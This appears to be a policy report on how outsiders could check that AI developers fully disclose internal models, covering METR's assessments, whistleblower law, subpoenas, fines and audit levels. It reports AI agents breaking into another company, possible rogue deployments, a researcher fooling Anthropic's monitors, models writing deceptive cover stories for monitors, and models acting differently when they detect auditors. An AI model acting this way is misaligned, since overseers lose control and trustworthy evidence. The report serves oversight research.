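A few outsiders have examined models while companies were using them internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to what they called their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

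The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without any public mention, which METR calls silent exit. Each company could also redact or anonymize that information. METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without comment.

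METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether only four took part or others started and then left. METR's website also names Amazon among the companies with which it is piloting risk assessments. Amazon may have joined later, and there is no sign that it left the first round, but the published list would look the same either way. The results may also make the industry look better than it was, because a company that disliked what METR was finding had the strongest reason to leave.

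METR produced some of the evidence itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring by posing as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks a real model would find this much harder, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

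METR relied on the companies' word for other things, including how staff used agents, how the monitoring worked, and the claim that nobody had intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. The companies also chose which models to share, and METR could not detect a stronger, withheld model by testing the shared ones. With a complete usage record, METR could have checked whether a company's staff were running any weights it had not shared.

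METR's assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR tentatively planned another for late 2026. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on the prototype in May or June and stopped running it by July 25, so both assessments could be done without error and still not cover it.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

More frequent reports would cover more models. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The reports would include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating other models or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The table lists some of the questions they want developers to answer and the risks they see in answering them.

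| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of the computing used to run models internally | Competitors learn of a new model early and speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering | Reveals proprietary methods; invites criticism of weak oversight |
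| Safeguards | What protections exist and how staff have tested them | Helps attackers or a misaligned model evade them |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company prohibits | Discourages the company from examining its own practices |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They accept that confidentiality would not remove a company's fear that the regulator itself will object to the details.

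If a company can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects: which worrying behaviors it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. None of these would reveal whether a model was used before it was reviewed. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had been running, but those questions would be among the most useful for checking completeness. An inspector could compare the number of deployments with the usage record, and work out from the durations when each one began. Answering these questions should take little extra work, since Charnock and colleagues already expect developers to compile an inventory of their internal models.

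They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false or incomplete statement against them. Regulators can do that only if they learn the truth. The prototype became public because its agents broke into another company, and it might have stayed unknown if they had remained in their sandbox. It is also unclear whether such a report would have had to include the prototype, because OpenAI says that staff used it for internal research, which could mean it helped with their research or they were only studying it.

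## Would insiders or legal compulsion bring out what was withheld?

Insiders can know things that a developer's records don't show. For example, if managers see an alarming test result and agree over lunch not to repeat the test, the log of the test may still exist, but it won't show their decision to ignore the result. Employees may also know that a colleague deleted a checkpoint or that a team left an experiment out of the inventory. An outsider can learn such things if someone volunteers them or if the law compels someone to answer.

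### How many people have to know?

Suppose 50 people know about a withheld finding, and each independently has a 2 percent chance per year of reporting it. The probability that all 50 stay silent for a year is 0.98^50, or 36 percent, so there is a 64 percent chance of at least one report. If only five people know, the chance is just under 10 percent. For n people who each have a yearly chance q, the formula for t years is:

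chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

| People who know | Within three months | Within a year | Within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 15 | 7% | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 95% |
| 150 | 53% | 95% | 99.99% |

The 2 percent is only an assumption. There seem to be no published figures on how often the staff of AI companies report concerns to authorities, or how often companies retaliate. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymized totals of employees' reports every year, starting January 1, 2027, but those totals won't show how many employees kept quiet.

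An outsider can treat a year without reports as evidence that the developer is hiding nothing, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people would have known. If she initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the developer was hiding something, silence from 50 such people lowers it to 3.9 percent, while silence from five lowers it only to 9.1 percent. She seldom knows that number, and a developer with something to hide will keep it small.

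The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues share bosses, contracts and fears. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that management has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 4 percent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one report from 50 people falls from 64 to 44 percent, and adding more witnesses could not raise it above 50 percent.

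Contracts can have a similar effect. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If such terms cut each person's chance of speaking from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 50 people would speak would be 39 percent.

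Companies also divide work into compartments, often for good security reasons. If 50 people work on a test but only five see the result, only those five can disclose it. Automation could reduce that number further. In Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, Claude reviewed the millions of flagged transcripts, and no employee has read most of them.

Sometimes no insider knows there is anything to report. According to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI took more than a week to realize that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face. Until then, apparently no employee could have reported OpenAI's role in the break-in.

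### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for whoever used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors.

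Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that those violations now include failing to report a critical safety incident and breaching the company's own safety framework. An engineer with no safety duties could therefore tell the Attorney General that a required incident report was missing.

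The law helps much less with findings that the company never had to report. An OpenAI employee who reported the wiki incident to the state would have struggled to name a violation. Without a violation, the law would have protected her only if she was a covered employee who saw a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI contrasts this with New York, which protects reports about significant harm to even one person.

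However, the protection covers more models than the reporting duty does. A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, but the company has no duty to report incidents involving those smaller models.

It is unclear who is covered. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only the few specialists in catastrophic risk, and that courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing, generally have no protection, and neither do outside evaluators. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large developer.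 An employee may also sue for damages. LawAI also says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### Protection in Europe and a federal bill

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including current staff, former employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers. A contractor in Dublin who reported a missing incident notification would probably have protection that a contractor in San Francisco would lack under SB 53.

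The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, mainly because it protects employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

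In mid-September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention. The letter cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer, but it mainly called for binding safety standards and independent audits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

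### A company's own channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows employees, contractors and interns to report to any outside authority, including Congress, without notifying the company. It also prohibits retaliation and provides an anonymous reporting line. These are improvements on 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

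However, the policy treats AI safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview those involved and normally update the person who reported it within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is not a formal investigation under the policy. Suppose an employee had complained in July that OpenAI was keeping the wiki quiet. If the company had treated this as a safety concern, the team could have closed the case after finding that senior executives knew the facts and had made the decision. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so the employee would have had a stronger case if a written rule had required disclosure.

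The policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. An appendix explains that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if someone might destroy the evidence.

Retaliation is hard to prove from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of when she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, other employees may have concluded that speaking up was risky.

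### What employees have revealed

The employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki described what OpenAI officials had known and how colleagues had resisted a wider investigation, which the wiki's edit history could not show. But outside researchers had found the messages without their help, and as far as the public knows, the insiders did not uncover the omission.

They also took the least protected route by going to journalists, who are not among the recipients named in SB 53. Under its policy, OpenAI could have disciplined anyone it identified. Reporters can offer anonymity and publish quickly, whereas California keeps employees' reports confidential, so the public may never hear of them.

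Mills (2026) drew on many more people for a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described debates at the two companies over whether to release their strongest models and whether to train new ones at all. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy monitors. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

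So many sources are hard to dismiss, though some may have been repeating what they heard from each other. If 2 percent of the people who know something speak out each year, about 1,200 people would have to know it for two dozen to speak out in a year. That many could plausibly share a general worry about unreleased models, as many of the staff must, but only five might know about a particular suppressed test. The Axios report mostly describes patterns of behavior, and a regulator could not use it to add a specific training run or test to a list.

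An insider can show that something was left out by naming a model or producing a test log, and may know whether colleagues withheld it deliberately. But she can't confirm that the rest of the disclosure is complete, because even an honest employee may not have heard of every model.

### Demanding documents and testimony

A regulator with the power to question people does not have to wait for volunteers. Suppose five employees know about a hidden run, and each has a 50 percent chance of admitting it under oath. If she questions all five, the chance that at least one will tell her is 97 percent, compared with 10 percent if she waits a year for a report. If she instead questions 100 of the company's 2,000 employees at random, the chance falls to 12 percent, though a tip about whom to question could make up most of the difference.

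In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used such powers to investigate safety incidents at AI developers. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The subpoenas covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed them. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify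 in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC is using its authority over unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. That authority is an awkward fit for a case in which an unreleased model broke into another company's systems, since no consumer had bought the model. The agency could argue that a developer misled its customers about safety, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a proposal for the FTC to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which would give the agency a more direct basis for acting.

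A subpoena also covers only what it describes, and the company does the searching. If the FTC asks for all documents about security incidents, the company's lawyers decide what counts as an incident and which files to search. They could easily leave out the files that matter, as Anthropic did in its July search for break-ins. It would be safer to demand whole sets of records, such as every scheduler log since January, and compare them with invoices from cloud companies. A company may withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, but the FTC's rules require it to list what it has withheld, so the agency can at least see that something is missing.

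Legal compulsion makes deliberate concealment much riskier, because destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Testimony can also fill gaps in the documents, especially if the FTC questions the engineers who run the computing clusters, since executives may not know about every model. The public may still learn little, because the agency generally keeps what it obtains confidential unless it brings a case.

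Lawsuits can also force disclosure, since each side can normally demand documents from the other. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. But the attorneys general can demand only documents relevant to that claim, which may exclude those about most internal models.

A letter from members of Congress doesn't legally require an answer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer their questions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Both men were in the House minority, which can't issue subpoenas on its own. A committee could have compelled an answer, and a knowingly false answer would have been a crime.

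### Liability for false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These rules could cover some omissions, because a statement can be literally true and still mislead. For example, the Attorney General might have a case against a company that announces "no other serious incidents" after privately deciding that a potentially catastrophic one was not serious.

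The prohibition applies to statements, so a company can avoid it by saying nothing. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the company to sign a statement that it has disclosed every reportable item, though lawyers would word it as narrowly as possible. SB 53 also exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. If Anthropic had stated in July that it knew of only three break-ins, the exemption would probably have applied. The threat of liability can therefore discourage lying but does little to make a company search harder.

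When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it took on another kind of liability. Under US securities law, investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. These claims can far exceed a regulator's fine, but they cover only facts important to an investor, and many safety findings would not qualify.

### Are the fines large enough?

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and it applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue has some duties under the act but can't be fined for breaching them. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever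 is higher, and can do so for an incomplete answer to a request for information.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue finds an alarming test result that it has a duty to report. Reporting it would delay a product by a month and cost $100 million in profit. If the company cares only about money, it will conceal the result unless the fine multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds $100 million. The table uses the probabilities of detection when five people know about the result and when 50 people do.

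| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Expected fine at 64% detection | Detection probability needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.64 million | Even 100% is not enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.9 million | Even 100% is not enough |
| EU | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $960 million | 6.7% |

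California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of this company's revenue. A prosecutor could perhaps count one omission several times, for example once for each quarterly summary that left it out, but it would take more than 100 violations to reach $100 million. The EU's fine would be large enough in principle, if the Act applied to the model. But the calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum every time it detected an omission, and regulators rarely do. The FDA, for example, had sent hundreds of warnings about unreported drug trials without imposing any fines.

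Companies also care about their reputation, their customers and the risk of stricter laws, and many of their employees care about safety for its own sake. Those motives probably matter more than a $1 million fine. But an omission threatens a company's reputation only if someone is likely to discover it.

### Bounties and leniency

A regulator could make detection more likely by paying people who report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If a bounty raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 2 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five people reports in a year would rise from 10 to 41 percent.

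SB 53 offers no bounty, and a share of its fines would be small. Ten to 30 percent of the $1 million maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, while Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. The fine would have to be about $6.7 million for a 30 percent share to match that. The state could pay a fixed reward instead. Bounties also attract weak claims and may tempt an employee to let a small violation grow before reporting it, so it would make sense to pay only for information that investigators confirm, and to pay more for early reports.

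Leniency gives the company itself a reason to come forward. American antitrust prosecutors offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. An AI developer may have no partners in an omission, but its employees could report it. If leniency ended as soon as an employee did so, the company would have a reason to confess first.

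The reduction would have to be large. Suppose the developer in the example discovers an old omission that could bring a $1.5 billion fine, and there is a 10 percent chance that a regulator will ever find out. Silence has an expected cost of $150 million, so confession is cheaper only if the regulator cuts the fine by more than 90 percent. If the chance of detection were 64 percent, a cut of more than 36 percent would be enough. Bounties and leniency therefore work well together, because a company that expects to be caught will confess in return for a smaller cut.

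SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. It doesn't guarantee a lower fine for a voluntary late disclosure, but the fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might take the correction into account. A more explicit rule could waive the fine for an honest oversight that the company reports within, for example, 30 days of discovering it, with smaller reductions for later reports. Without a deadline, a company could hide an alarming result until its product was on sale, then disclose it and still receive a reduced fine. The regulator would need evidence of when the company discovered the omission, and an employee who was there might be the only person willing to provide it.

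## Which audits could support a statement that nothing was left out?

No AI developer is known to have undergone an audit that could support a statement that nothing was left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They say auditors can detect undisclosed training runs only at level 3 or above. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

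### The four assurance levels

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Possible readiness | What auditors cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; written statements; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Undisclosed systems or runs; any intentional concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
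| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of how the company divides its computing; interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Undisclosed runs or systems; long-running concealment; problems in anything they did not sample |
| 3: high | Several years | The weights of all models; compute accounting; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitors or collusion; tampered chips |
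| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read its release checklists, so they may catch a company that published only its most flattering results. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers use. But they assume that whatever they didn't sample resembles what they sampled, and a developer hiding a run will try to keep it out of the sample.

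A level 3 auditor could conclude that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold if the compute accounting was good enough. For a fleet of a million chips, that would take complete job records and random checks as well as subtraction. The auditor could also read internal messages about safety, which matters for findings because compute accounting would not reveal a decision to ignore a bad test result. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would still not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high.

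Level 4 is meant to detect even fairly small hidden runs and selective disclosure. Several audit teams would work independently, destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering, and offer bounties to people who report unexplained computing. The developer would also keep tamper-evident logs. In a typical design, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry breaks the chain. These logs protect only what someone recorded, because leaving a job out from the start doesn't break the chain.

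### Has any audit gone beyond level 1?

When the levels came out, Fortune (2026) compared level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already used. Those evaluations often covered only the final checkpoint before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and is trying to become such an evaluator itself.

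The best candidate for an audit above level 1 is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staffing and AI use. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

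The length of the work, the interviews and the private documents fit level 2. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which was the part of the project closest to full compute accounting. METR does not appear to have assigned the assessment a level. It looks like a level 2 audit of one subject, and it was never meant to establish whether Anthropic had disclosed every model.

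After the Hugging Face attack, METR examined one incident at OpenAI in depth, within a period that OpenAI had set. Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it has planned pilots but does not aim to become the main auditor.

### What does an attestation add?

Auditors take some of what a developer tells them on trust, and at level 1 they take most of it on trust. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, rested partly on the company's written assurances. An evaluator can test how a model behaves, but the results may not show how the developer trained it or what else the staff have noticed. When METR reviewed a risk report on Anthropic's models that year, it saw the unredacted draft and obtained further written and spoken evidence from the company. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood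 a developer that tried to game the review.

A signed statement is weak evidence that a list is complete, because people who are hiding something will often sign too. Suppose 10 percent of developers are hiding a run, 80 percent of those sign anyway, and all the honest ones sign. A signature then lowers the chance of a hidden run only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. Staff who left out a run by mistake will sign in good faith every time, so a signature does not lower the chance of an accidental omission.

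An attestation is still worth having, because it makes someone responsible for the claim and may expose the company to liability if the claim is false. It is more useful if it also describes how staff searched, so that an auditor can check the search. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

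### Six layers of verification

The scheme by Baker and colleagues is designed for states that do not trust each other, so it can't rely on attestations. It has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own work | One side may not trust the supplier; older chips may need replacing |
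| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and better tests for deceptive code |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Depends on how well people can lie |
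| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for third parties to verify |

The layers are meant to fail for different reasons. A developer that defeats a chip's security features still has to explain the building's power use, and an engineer could still report a developer that fools the power sensors. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which allows for some overlap. For example, network taps and analog sensors may both depend on the same trusted computers to analyze their data, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews.

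Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation, and they already have intelligence agencies. The three hardware layers still need much more research, so for now a verifier would have to rely mostly on people.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose an auditor has three ways to find a hidden run. Job logs would reveal 60 percent of such runs, power meters 50 percent and interviews 30 percent. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given run is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14 percent.

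But suppose the auditor reads the job logs, installs the meters and interviews the staff only at computing clusters listed in the developer's own register. If 40 percent of hidden runs take place elsewhere, none of the three checks can find them. If the job logs still catch 60 percent of all hidden runs, they must reveal every hidden run at the listed clusters, so the other two checks add nothing. The chance of missing a hidden run is 40 percent, the same as with the job logs alone.

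The table shows the cases in between, assuming that each check's overall success rate stays the same and that the checks fail independently at the listed clusters.

| Hidden runs at unlisted clusters | Hidden runs that all three checks miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 40% |

If the auditor began with a 10 percent suspicion of a hidden run, a clean result lowers it to 1.5 percent in the first row but only to 4.3 percent in the last. In the last row, a fourth check that started from the register would not help, however good it was. But even if a check of cloud companies' customer lists revealed only 30 percent of hidden runs, wherever they took place, it would reduce the share missed from 40 to 28 percent.

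The same reasoning applies to the six layers. If each layer caught half of all violations and they failed independently, 1.6 percent of violations would escape all six. If the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, but the two groups failed independently of each other, 25 percent would escape.

The model under test can also be a weak point that audits share. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but a model that recognized its auditors could distort every behavioral test they ran.

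### How much assurance is enough?

Several developers will soon have to decide what to ask of an auditor. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in a White House accord signed in September 2026 to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit or what makes an auditor independent, so two companies could meet it with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the criticism seems fair.

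Some people want assurance close to what a treaty would require. Their best argument is that a developer has the strongest reason to hide the information that matters most, and audits at levels 1 and 2 largely assume that the developer is honest. A government might also refuse to slow its own AI development unless it could see that its rivals were slowing theirs. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in its Plan A proposal. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan as one in which the two countries would let each other see all their AI research, and anyone could run any experiment that any AI researcher could run.

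This kind of assurance is not available yet. A regulator that insisted on level 4 today would get no audit at all, whereas a level 2 audit could already expose careless record-keeping and selective reporting. Total transparency would also show everyone how to train the best models, including anyone who wanted to build a dangerous one. People who favor strict verification can answer that it will never be ready unless governments pay for the research now.

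Others would accept disclosure of every material risk. On this view, the public needs to know how dangerous a company's work is, and a list of every experiment would be mostly irrelevant to that. Financial audits similarly focus on material errors, and METR's terms at Anthropic also reflect this approach. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on what was missing.

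Whoever decides what is material must first see everything. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had given it both, but the comparison could not have revealed a finding that Anthropic left out of both.

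Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to verify or audit companies' safety claims, because companies rarely state them in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra would therefore make the evidence public, so that people outside the company and its chosen evaluators could judge it. This is a strong objection to an auditor's certificate of safety, but a weaker one to a narrower check, such as whether a developer has listed every training run above 10^25 FLOP, because that check doesn't require agreement on how dangerous the runs were. Publishing more evidence gives outsiders more material to compare, but it doesn't reveal what the developer held back.

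Developers object to deep audits, citing secrecy, cost and security. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that some, including details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted parts of METR's report to protect information that could speed up other developers. These are better reasons to keep details from the public than from an auditor, who can work on company premises with company devices. The auditor could still report how many runs she checked, what share of the computing those runs used and which records she could not see.

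Auditors would cost the largest companies relatively little. An audit at $5 million a year would be about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The new hardware that level 4 may need could cost far more. Cankaya ideally wants monitoring equipment to cost no more than 1 percent of the price of the chips, which would be $300 million for a million chips at $30,000 each. Small developers would struggle to pay even for level 2, which is a reason to match the level to the danger. Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

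Security is probably the developers' best objection, because every outsider with access to weights or training methods gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward. An auditor can reduce the danger by leaving the data where it is. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test software that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

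Working inside the company can compromise auditors' independence. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that seating auditors among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One member of METR's team at Anthropic discussed a job there during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that outside assessments of AI systems still come from vendors that the companies select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. From level 3 upward, Brundage and colleagues would likewise require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.
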